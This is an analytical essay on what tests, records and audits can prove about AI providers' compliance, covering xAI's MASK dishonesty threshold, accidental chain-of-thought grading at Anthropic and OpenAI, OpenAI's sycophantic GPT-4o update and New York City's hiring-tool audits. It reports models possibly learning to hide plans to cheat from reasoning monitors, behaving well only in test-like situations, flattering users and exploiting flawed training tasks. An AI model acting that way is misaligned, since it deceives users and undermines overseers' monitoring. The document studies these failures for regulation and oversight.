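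xAI also suggested a partial cause for the high rate. Its safety training had taught the model to answer every request that did not clearly express a prohibited intention. A measure against misuse may therefore have worsened the score that xAI used for loss of control. A provider has to weigh such conflicts when it chooses measures, and neither score shows whether xAI did so before it trained the model.

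Here, a test result is good evidence about a process, because the company's own figure shows that it did not apply its rule as written. A rate of 40% would have been much less informative, because it would have met the criterion without showing that anyone had a good reason for choosing MASK or for setting the limit at 50%.

#### What xAI changed

When the AI Lab Watch blog republished *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* a week later, xAI had not replied. xAI (2025) kept the threshold in its revised framework of December, still with no exception for programming models. Its later documents do change some of what the post had criticized. The published rates also vary a great deal, partly because the test changed:

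| Model | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | MASK |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | MASK-Rectified |

The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page in Microsoft's model catalog. The model meets the criterion only when it reasons before answering, and xAI's framework does not specify which setting counts. Grok 4.20 has a similar problem because it can run as a single agent or as several agents working together. xAI gives no MASK result for the multi-agent mode because the test's instructions interfere with those the agents need.

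xAI penalized deception and other harmful tendencies while training Grok 4.20, sometimes in situations designed to provoke them. The lower rate might mean that the model had become more honest, or that it had learned how to behave in situations resembling the test. xAI itself offers a third possibility, which is that the model had become better at following instructions.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) introduces a corrected scoring rule that no longer counts a false statement as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. This deals with cases like the zoo assistant, but it makes the new rates impossible to compare with the old threshold. Between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 the rate nearly tripled, and a limit of 50% would not have drawn anyone's attention to the change.

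The June 2026 framework no longer mentions MASK or gives any numerical threshold. xAI now says it reviews "risk tiers" and makes an overall judgment from all the evidence, including tests by human experts. This could lead to better decisions than a generous limit on one benchmark. The Grok 4.6 card reports that the model scored below the framework's safety thresholds on dangerous biological and chemical knowledge, but the public framework does not state those thresholds, so outsiders can't check this claim as they checked the one about Grok Code Fast 1.

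### Confirming that measures are in force

Some measures are easy to test. If a provider says that a filter blocks requests for weapons instructions, testers can send such requests, but they still have to test the whole measure. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks of its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes staff attacking the company's system for monitoring training to see whether it would miss misbehavior. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected the report to make clear that staff had attacked only one key component of the system.

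Other measures restrict how developers train models, and a well-known one concerns models' reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers use other models to check it for signs of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

This kind of monitoring depends on developers hiding the model's chain of thought from the grader used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. The grader is often another language model. If it reads the chain of thought and gives a low score whenever the model writes that it intends to cheat, the model may learn to leave out the intention and cheat anyway.

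Korbak, Carroll and Baker refer to OpenAI's "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimization pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier models. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes a weaker aim of avoiding "strong" pressure of this kind. If OpenAI applied weak pressure by accident, it would break the commitment but arguably not violate the weaker aim.

#### The errors at Anthropic and OpenAI

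In 2026 both companies disclosed that some of their graders had received chains of thought by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* gives figures for both. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies the risks of misaligned AI. OpenAI had sent it a draft of the report that the review covers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
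| Models | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Several, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant |
| Extent | About 8% of reinforcement learning episodes | 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| Discovery | During the development of Mythos Preview | Through a new automated scan of past training runs |
| Time unnoticed | Long enough to affect two earlier models | Apparently until after the release of GPT-5.4 Thinking |

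The 8% error was not Anthropic's first of this kind. A separate fault had exposed a much smaller number of chains of thought near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Anthropic noticed and reported that fault but missed the larger one in the same model. With Opus 4, an earlier model, the exposure seems to have resulted from confusion inside the company about whether to avoid it at all. It is therefore less clear for Anthropic than for OpenAI that the company always had a settled policy against such exposure.

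OpenAI staff built a system that detects training on chains of thought and ran it on earlier training runs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March. Korbak and colleagues presumably did not know about the error when they restated the commitment, because they were announcing an additional test that OpenAI would first report for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's report came at least a month after the system card, since Redwood's review of the draft already compares the error with one Anthropic disclosed in April.

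Before OpenAI's disclosure, outside researchers had credited the company with apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure, based partly on how openly the models, including the older o3, described their plans to misbehave. That behavior was consistent both with OpenAI following its policy and with OpenAI breaking it in a small share of its training.

#### Whether the exposure could have affected rewards

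At Anthropic, graders mistakenly received the model's chain of thought in tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, in office work, and in a small set of science and mathematics problems. A grader that receives a chain of thought may still ignore it. Some commentators argue that nothing can have gone wrong in these tasks, because the grader only had to establish whether the model had completed them. The model's reasoning would then have had no effect on its reward.

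Others reply that graders often follow written instructions that cover more than whether the model succeeded. For example, a developer might tell a grader to mark down dishonest conduct, which would make a model's written plan to cheat relevant to the grade. Even a grader with no such instruction might react to the plan.

The damage depends on how the graders treat the reasoning as well as on the share of episodes exposed. Exposing 8% of episodes to graders that disregard the reasoning could do less damage than exposing 1.5% to graders that penalize it. To find out how the graders treat it, someone would have to examine their instructions or, as OpenAI did, compare the scores they give with and without the chain of thought.

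#### What OpenAI inferred from its tests

OpenAI concluded that the accidental grading was unlikely to have made its models substantially harder to monitor. According to Redwood, it had two main lines of evidence:

- Graders that saw the chain of thought gave much the same scores as graders that did not. The two kinds of grader agreed about as often as graders without access agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly.
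- A monitorability score, which measures how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately let graders see chains of thought. Various properties of the reasoning did not change, even though all but one of the experiments had more affected samples than any released model.

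Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI. The evidence removed about 80% of the reviewer's additional concern about deploying the models. If the graders had relied heavily on the reasoning, their scores would probably have differed, and if the models had become much more secretive, the monitorability score would probably have fallen.

But the tests were much less sensitive to a rare effect. The reviewer imagines that a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts and that the grader lowers its score only in those cases. For GPT-5.4 Thinking the affected share of all attempts would be

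1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 15 in a million. (The review itself gives a figure ten times as high, which appears to be a slip.) The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while its reasoning otherwise stayed the same. The graders' average scores would hardly differ, and the monitorability score might not change at all. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered this unlikely but could not share their reasons.

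OpenAI's results are much more probable if the error had no effect than if it did great and obvious damage, but only slightly more probable than if it suppressed a few rare statements. The reviewer put the probability of such suppression at roughly 3%. A model affected in this way would probably still reveal a harmful action in its reasoning while carrying it out, but researchers would have lost evidence that its goals were misaligned.

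The size of modern training runs makes a small effect harder to dismiss. Two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because of differences in their instructions, so the comparison could miss an effect of 1%. If the whole run involved ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, an effect of that size would apply to as many as

10,000,000,000,000 × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

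This may be more training than in almost any published study of how quickly such pressure changes a model's reasoning. OpenAI knows the true figure but treats it as commercially sensitive. Its own experiments help, but they examined other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and a tendency to mention alarming goals could change faster or slower than those.

How convincing the report is also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The reviewer found it very reasonable when assuming that the missing details would support its conclusion, but not convincing at all when assuming that OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure readers. OpenAI did add answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication. A regulator would have to decide which assumption to make, or obtain the missing details.

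#### Small harm and an adequate process are different conclusions

The evidence supports the conclusion that OpenAI's error probably did little harm, but not that OpenAI had an adequate process for keeping chains of thought away from its graders. The process failed for several models, and the company discovered this only after it built a tool to look for such failures. Nobody chose to limit the exposure to 1.5%, so its small size is not evidence of good control.

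Anthropic drew the same distinction about its own work in its risk update, which acknowledges errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic does not believe these errors pose significant safety risks for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, but it admits that this level of rigor would be inadequate for the more capable models it expects to build. Redwood likewise thinks that companies that cannot reliably prevent such mistakes will eventually impose huge risks on themselves and others.

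The behavioral tests are still worth having, because a company could follow the rule perfectly and end up with a model whose reasoning is uninformative. Redwood mentions two ways this could happen. Developers train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, which can pass on old faults, and rewards for a polished final answer can change how a model writes its reasoning. Redwood considers it very plausible that both matter more than the accidental grading did. A monitorability score could detect some of this damage, whatever its cause, even when a record shows that no grader saw a chain of thought.

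Misbehavior can also expose a process failure. Before training, Anthropic screens its training tasks for flaws, such as ways to earn a reward without doing the work. Staff found and fixed numerous problems this way, but they know the screening missed some, because Mythos Preview behaved in concerning ways on the flawed tasks that remained. Good behavior throughout would have been weaker evidence that the screening was thorough than this misbehavior was that it had gaps.

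### Deciding on release: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A provider with good estimates and working measures can still make a poor release decision. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw it four days later and described its own mistakes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

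The company had three kinds of evidence about the model's general behavior before the release:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
| A trial (A/B test) with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert staff who talked with the model at length | Some said that it "felt" slightly off |

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research had not become part of the release process. OpenAI had identified the risk but had not estimated it for this update, and good results on the other tests could not substitute for that estimate.

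The user trial was a poor substitute because people may prefer a new version if it is more helpful or if it flatters them, so a favorable result was likely either way. The trial also relied on the kind of user approval that had contributed to the problem. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

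None of the experts explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between positive measurements and the experts' vague impression, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and the user trial overrule the experts (Willison, 2025).

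This is easier to see in hindsight. Expert testers may have had similar doubts about earlier updates that turned out well, and OpenAI does not say how often that happened. A company that withheld every model that felt slightly off to someone might release very few. But someone who saw only the good test results would not have known that experts had objected, or why management released the update anyway.

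It is also impossible to tell from the scores what role a test plays in the decision to release a model. At the time, OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. Bad results on certain safety tests would have directly stopped a release, but bad results on these would not. Two companies could publish the same deception score even if one had to pass the test before release and the other could ignore it.

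OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to experts' conversations with the model, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

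A better sycophancy score on a later model would be evidence that OpenAI had dealt with that particular fault. The company could show that it had changed how it makes release decisions by producing records of a release it delayed because of experts' doubts, despite good scores.

### Monitoring, revision and the errors that companies disclose

After releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI spent two days watching early use and users' feedback. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the update had a problem. That night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Through monitoring, OpenAI had found within days a problem that the tests before release had missed. The evidence that OpenAI monitored the model is its account of what staff noticed and did, which an inspector could compare with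 dated messages and logs.

Revision is harder to judge from a company's test results. xAI kept its dishonesty threshold for months after releasing a model that exceeded it, and later removed the threshold without giving a reason in the new framework. Internal records might show whether xAI carefully reviewed MASK's suitability as a test or never considered the question, but the published scores are compatible with either.

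It would be a mistake to estimate how common process failures are from the cases that companies have disclosed. An outsider learns of an internal error only if the company finds it and then decides to publish it:

P(disclosed | error) = P(found | error) × P(published | found)

Suppose two companies each make ten errors. The first searches carefully, finds eight and publishes seven. The second hardly searches, finds one and keeps it secret. The first company has the worse public record, although both made the same number of errors and the first is now better able to correct its own. OpenAI found its grading error because it had built a scanner, so the lack of a similar announcement from a company without a scanner is very weak evidence that the company has made no such error.

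The disclosed cases may also be unusual in how much harm they did. A company has less to lose from announcing an error if follow-up tests suggest that the consequences were minor, so it may disclose such errors more readily. But an error that obviously affects millions of users, like the sycophantic update, is hard to keep quiet. Nobody can tell from the published cases alone which tendency is stronger.

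## Documentation duties and the case for tests over paperwork

Most of what outsiders know about the grading errors at Anthropic and OpenAI comes from the companies' own reports. The AI Act also relies on companies' accounts of their own work, since Article 11 requires providers to demonstrate compliance through technical documentation. Skeptics object that a company can write almost anything, while a test at least measures the product. Whether a test is better evidence depends on which claim about the document is in dispute.

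### Existence, accuracy and timing

A provider that says it has met a documentation duty is claiming that the document exists, that it is accurate, and that the provider wrote it when the law required. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, a provider might write an accurate file two years late, the night before an inspection, or finish a file on time but fill it with false statements.

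| Claim | What a test score can contribute | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The document exists | Nothing | A copy of it |
| It is accurate | Support for, or a contradiction of, what it says about the model's behavior | A comparison of each statement with what it describes |
| The provider wrote it on time | Nothing about the date of writing | Dated versions that the provider can't alter afterward |

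Scores can also be part of what a provider has to document, since technical documentation is incomplete without test results. But a provider can run the tests without writing the documentation.

An invented example shows how a score can expose a false statement. The documentation for a recruitment tool states that the tool agrees with expert recruiters on 92% of applications, whatever the applicant's age. A laboratory runs 400 applications from people under 50 and 400 from people over 50, and has the same recruiters judge them all. Agreement is 92% for the younger group and 80% for the older one. The standard error of the difference is

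√(0.92 × 0.08 / 400 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 400) = 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points. The gap of 12 points is five times as large, so chance is a very poor explanation. If the older applicants' files were no harder to judge, the statement is false for the version that the laboratory tested.

The result doesn't show how the false statement got into the file. The provider may have made it up. Or it may have tested an earlier version of the model, for which the statement was true, and then changed the model without revising the file. Failing to revise it would breach the duty to keep the documentation current. An investigator would need the earlier version and the file's revision history to tell which happened. If the laboratory had found 92% for both groups, the statement would have been right, but the provider might still have guessed it.

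Many statements in technical documentation are not about the model's behavior, so testing the model cannot show that they are false. One example is a statement that two analysts examined 40,000 records for bias last March. Sometimes a reader can find an error without testing anything. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied the reports on hiring software that New York City requires employers to publish. In some of them, the selection rate for a group did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied, although all three figures were in the same table.

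### The argument for giving tests more weight

The argument for tests starts from the purpose of the law. People want recruitment tools that treat applicants fairly and chatbots that don't give dangerous advice. Documentation is useful only if it helps achieve this, and a test measures the result directly.

Records are also easy to produce, and a company may keep them mainly to appear compliant. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman found that many employers responded to civil rights law by setting up anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices, which signaled compliance whether or not managers treated anyone differently. She argued that courts came to accept these symbolic structures as evidence of compliance without looking closely enough at whether they worked. An AI company could similarly have a risk register and an ethics committee that have never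 changed a decision.

Another advantage of tests is that outsiders can repeat them. Anyone with access to a chatbot can ask it the same questions and publish a conflicting result, but only the company and its inspectors can check an entry in its risk register. On this argument, a regulator that has both a score and a record should give the score more weight.

Scholars of regulation have debated a similar choice between performance-based regulation, which requires a company to achieve a specified result and lets it decide how, and management-based regulation, which requires a company to assess its own risks and plan how to control them. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) places almost all Western regulation of AI so far in the management-based category. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer argued in 2003 that management-based regulation suits industries where companies differ too much for a single technical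 rule and where regulators can't easily measure the results. If tests measured the safety of AI as well as their defenders assume, there would be less reason to regulate it this way.

Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, doubt that tests can do this for AI in general. AI systems have too many uses and change too quickly for regulators to rely on uniform performance tests, and the uses of a general-purpose model are limited mainly by its users' imagination. They make an exception for narrow products such as a car's AI-assisted brakes, which they say should pass the same test as any other brakes.

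### Convincing documents about systems that don't exist

A study of language models supports the concern about cheap records. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, wanted to find out how well language models judge compliance with the AI Act. They needed technical documentation for the models to read, but companies publish hardly any, and paying experts to write it would have been too expensive. They therefore had gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that they chose partly for its price, write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems:

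1. The model wrote overviews of systems for eight uses, including credit scoring, exam proctoring and emergency dispatch.
2. For each overview and each of five articles of the Act (9, 10, 12, 14 and 15), it wrote profiles specifying whether and how the system would breach the article.
3. It turned each profile into an excerpt of technical documentation, written as if by the system's provider.

Marino and colleagues steered a third of the excerpts toward compliance and the rest toward violations. Six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers then rated the excerpts, with three people reading each one. When asked how likely a large European company would be to hand such a document to its assessor, they gave a median answer of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

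The experts also rated the probability that each system complied with the article in question. Of their 360 ratings, 111 were a 5, the highest possible rating and the most common. The systems did not exist, so nobody had examined any data or assessed any risks for them. The experts' task was to judge each system as described, so they made no mistake in doing this. An assessor who sees only a provider's file has to rely on the description in the same way.

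The study included no real documents, so it doesn't show whether experts could tell real documents from invented ones. An assessor can also ask questions and request the data, which the experts couldn't do. The experts sometimes disagreed. Their agreement was 0.651, where 1 is perfect, and one excerpt about credit scoring got ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from one harsh rater and one generous one, and excluding both raised the figure to 0.786.

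Marino and colleagues then gave ten language models the same task and compared their ratings with the experts' median. Results for four of the models, all since superseded, show how much they varied:

| Model | Agreement with experts (weighted kappa) | Rated higher than experts | Rated lower than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
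| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were within one point of the experts' on 113 of the 120 excerpts, but neither the model nor the experts could tell from an excerpt whether the document was true. A provider could have one model write its documentation and another grade it, then revise the text until the grade was high enough. Marino and colleagues mention the risk that developers will manipulate their documentation in this way.

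If a company that skipped the work can produce equally convincing documents, unverified documents have the same weakness as a test that nearly every company passes.

### Volkswagen: one test passed by design, another that exposed the fraud

Companies can also make a test result meaningless, as Volkswagen did with software that detected when a car was being tested. Its diesel cars met the American limit on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but on the road they switched to a mode that gave more power and better fuel economy. Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that emissions on the road were more than 40 times the limit. The deception lasted nearly seven years and led to a $14.7 billion judgment against the company.

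The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had dealt with a similar case in the 1990s. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, explains that makers of heavy truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions under more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. Their engines passed, but switched to a more polluting mode after some time on the open road. According to Coglianese and Nash, the trucks emitted more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, and the manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million.

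Yet defenders of tests can cite Volkswagen too, because independent tests led to its exposure. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, reported on diesel cars they had driven on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Two Volkswagens emitted far more than the limit, and nothing in the company's paperwork had indicated this to regulators.

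The road tests worked because Volkswagen had not designed its engines to pass them, which is a good reason for regulators to vary their tests and keep some secret. The road tests also measured the emissions that the law limited, but they did not show why those emissions were so high. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems, and it admitted to the software only in September 2015, after regulators pressed it for an explanation.

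A company can also pass a test honestly and still defeat the test's purpose. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese describes American rules that required child-resistant medicine containers. Manufacturers complied, but adults found the containers so hard to open that many left them open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Early airbags passed tests with dummies the size of an average man but endangered children and smaller adults. A bias score could likewise hide harm to any group the test leaves out.

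### New York City's published bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is close to the kind of rule that the argument for tests supports, because it requires employers to publish a measure of what their hiring software does. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit and they have given the required notices. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary online. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

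For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the rate is the share of the group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing that ratio. The law doesn't require auditors to examine bias by age or disability.

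#### How many employers published an audit

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in the fall of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job applicants might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices telling applicants about the software from 13 (about 3%). Only 11 employers had published both.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a report may have no such tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool because staff give more weight to other information. Two employers with identical software can reach different conclusions. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The "null compliance" in the title means that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation.

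The published scores were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. An employer has a reason to withhold a low ratio, since it could help someone sue for discrimination and the city's penalties may cost less than a lawsuit.

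#### Whether the published audits were accurate and on time

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a larger set of 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8, though one audit can contain many ratios, so the overall share of low ratios could still be small. Even a good ratio could mean very little, because some audits used scores that the auditor had produced with a random number generator. The city's rules also let employers rely on data pooled from several companies, so an employer could post an audit that included none of its own applicants.

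Most audits (83%) lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by supposing that all the applicants with missing information belonged to a single group:

lowest selection rate = selected / (known applicants + missing)

highest selection rate = (selected + missing) / (known applicants + missing)

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to belong to a group, the highest selection rate for any group is 50%, and the race of another 50 applicants is unknown. The group's published impact ratio is 0.9. If all 50 belonged to the group, its ratio would be 0.6 if the tool had rejected them all (a selection rate of 45/150) and 1.27 if it had selected them all. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all applicants with missing demographic data belonged to the group in question, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8.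 They accept that this assumption is unrealistic. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

For 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find when the employer had started using the tool, so they could not tell whether the audit came first. They found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers and auditors posted the new report at the same web address as the old one, which erased the evidence that the earlier report had existed.

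The city's rules allow many of these problems. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

#### The state comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City staff had checked 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same 32. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department responsible.

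City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a research and analytics division.

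### What follows from weak records

New York's experience undermines the idea that scores let regulators avoid paperwork. Employers publish the score in a document, so someone still has to check whether the document exists, is accurate and was published on time.

Those who favor tests over paperwork are right that the law's purpose is safe systems. If a duty to keep records does nothing for safety, legislators have reason to repeal it or replace it with a performance standard, but regulators have to enforce it until they do.

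Unverified records can be nearly worthless, but that does not make a test score stronger evidence that the provider carried out a required activity. In an example with invented numbers, a regulator thinks there is a 70% chance that a provider examined its training data, and the provider submits a report of the examination. Since 95% of companies that did the work could supply such a report, and so could 90% of those that didn't, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06. The provider also passes the invented bias test described earlier, and a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.12. Even if the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they raise the probability to only 73%.

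The regulator could instead verify the report. An inspector might pick 20 of the records it discusses, look them up in the stored data, ask the analyst why some received less weight in training, and compare the answers with the dated history of the data set. If 90% of companies that did the work would pass this check and only 5% of the others would, the likelihood ratio is 18, and a pass raises the probability that the company did the work to 98%.

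Such checks take time and skill, and an agency may do them badly. But the comptroller's staff identified many more potential problems in the same 32 audits than the city had, so the city's reading of them was partly at fault. Coglianese and Crum compare management-based regulation to a dog's leash, which protects other people only while someone holds it, and documentation duties likewise need a regulator that reads the documents it files.

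Outsiders who repeat a test and get the same result can be more confident that a statement about the model's behavior is accurate, and a regulator that cares mainly about immediate harm might reasonably spend most of its budget on such tests. But repeating a bias test can't show whether a company examined its data, since Birch, the invented company that never did, would pass every time.

### When a certificate stands in for a safety test

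The reverse error is to treat evidence of a process as proof of how a model behaves. Suppose a hospital asks a vendor whether its chatbot gives safe advice about children's medicines, and the vendor sends its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A certification body issues this certificate after auditing an organization's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. The standard sets no maximum rate of dangerous answers. The certificate also has a defined scope, which may not include the chatbot.

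The vendor's staff may have found that the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 200 such conversations. They may also have recorded the problem, planned to fix it in the next version, and obtained management's approval to keep selling the current one. This could be consistent with a working management system, because the standard leaves the organization to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The hospital would learn more from a test of 1,000 similar conversations, which would have a 99% chance of producing at least one dangerous recommendation.

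The certificate may still be weak evidence of safety if well-managed companies tend to build safer models. As with Mant and Hicks's hospitals, someone would first have to show that the process improves the outcome, for example by comparing the models of certified and uncertified developers. The certificate is more useful for checking whether the vendor has a procedure for handling a report that its chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, which the hospital's test can't reveal.

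## Evidence that bears directly on a process

An assessor can learn little about how a provider worked by examining the finished model, but the work usually produces records, data, logs or proofs. This direct process evidence can be false or incomplete, so the assessor needs to know what each kind can establish and how it can fail.

### Inspecting the training data

Anyone with the training data can count the records for each group and compare the groups' outcomes. Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, did this with a public data set of 1,000 German credit records before training a model to score loan applicants. They calculated a disparate impact ratio, similar to the impact ratio in New York City's bias audits. For age the ratio was 0.286, below their minimum of 0.50, so the data failed the check.

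A figure like this describes the data directly, but people can miscalculate it. For gender, the study's results table gives a ratio of 0.818, just above the minimum of 0.80. Its text gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. An auditor with the data could quickly find out which is right.

Inspecting a data set shows what it contains now, but not whether the provider used this file for training or examined the data beforehand.

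### Interviewing staff

Interviews can uncover reasons nobody wrote down, such as why an analyst compared men with women but ignored age. They can also show that two teams understand a rule differently, as may have happened at Anthropic with the rule on whether graders should see a model's reasoning.

Employees interviewed about a process can forget what happened, and they may want to protect themselves or their company. An inspector learns most from answers that are easy to check. For example, the inspector can ask the analyst to open the bias analysis and run it again, rather than ask whether the team examined the data for bias. Asking two people separately about the same decision makes a rehearsed story harder to keep up.

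### Version histories and decision records

A version history lists each change to a file with its author and date. Together with meeting minutes and approvals, it might show that a provider found a gap in its data on 3 March, chose a remedy on 10 March and trained the model in April. A dishonest provider could create all these records later and backdate them, so the dates need protection.

The usual protection against rewriting a history is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. If each entry in a history includes the hash of the previous entry, altering an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it. A provider that sends its latest hash to an outsider every week can't rewrite entries from earlier weeks without the outsider being able to tell.

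*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that lists the documents used at each step and a fingerprint of the resulting model. Checking the ledger establishes that the record is intact and traceable, but not that the company carried out the training correctly. A false entry is still false after the ledger is sealed, and a decision made over the phone may not be recorded at all.

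### Sampling logs

Training logs are too long for anyone to read in full, so an inspector reads a random sample. If a share p of training episodes (a model's attempts at training tasks) has a fault, the probability that a sample of n episodes includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Anthropic's grading error affected about 8% of episodes. A random sample of 100 episodes would have had about a 99.98% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one affected episode.

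| Share of episodes with the fault | Chance that 100 episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

The calculation assumes that the inspector draws the episodes at random from the whole training run. Anthropic's error affected only certain kinds of task, so a sample of programming tasks would have missed it. A company that chooses the sample itself can avoid the faulty episodes.

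It also assumes that the inspector recognizes the fault. An inspector who doesn't know that the grader should not see the model's reasoning would find nothing odd about a log in which the grader sees it. If inspectors notice the fault in only one of every ten affected episodes, their chance of finding the 8% error in a sample of 100 episodes falls to 55%.

Rare faults are easier to find if the inspector knows where to look. Suppose a fault affects 0.01% of all episodes, all of them in the last 1% of training. The fault then affects 1% of the episodes in that part, and a sample of 100 of those episodes has a 63% chance of including at least one affected episode. Software can also search for this particular fault by changing only the written reasoning in an episode and checking whether the grader's score changes.

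A sample with no faults is also informative. If an inspector finds no fault in 100 random episodes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all episodes contain one.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can produce signed evidence of which software they are running. They contain a trusted execution environment, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine and even from the machine's operator. In remote attestation, the processor hashes the program and signs a report of the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider who has the approved program's hash can check that the machine started with that program. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of this evidence depends on the hardware used, an up-to-date list of approved software, and trust in the vendor.

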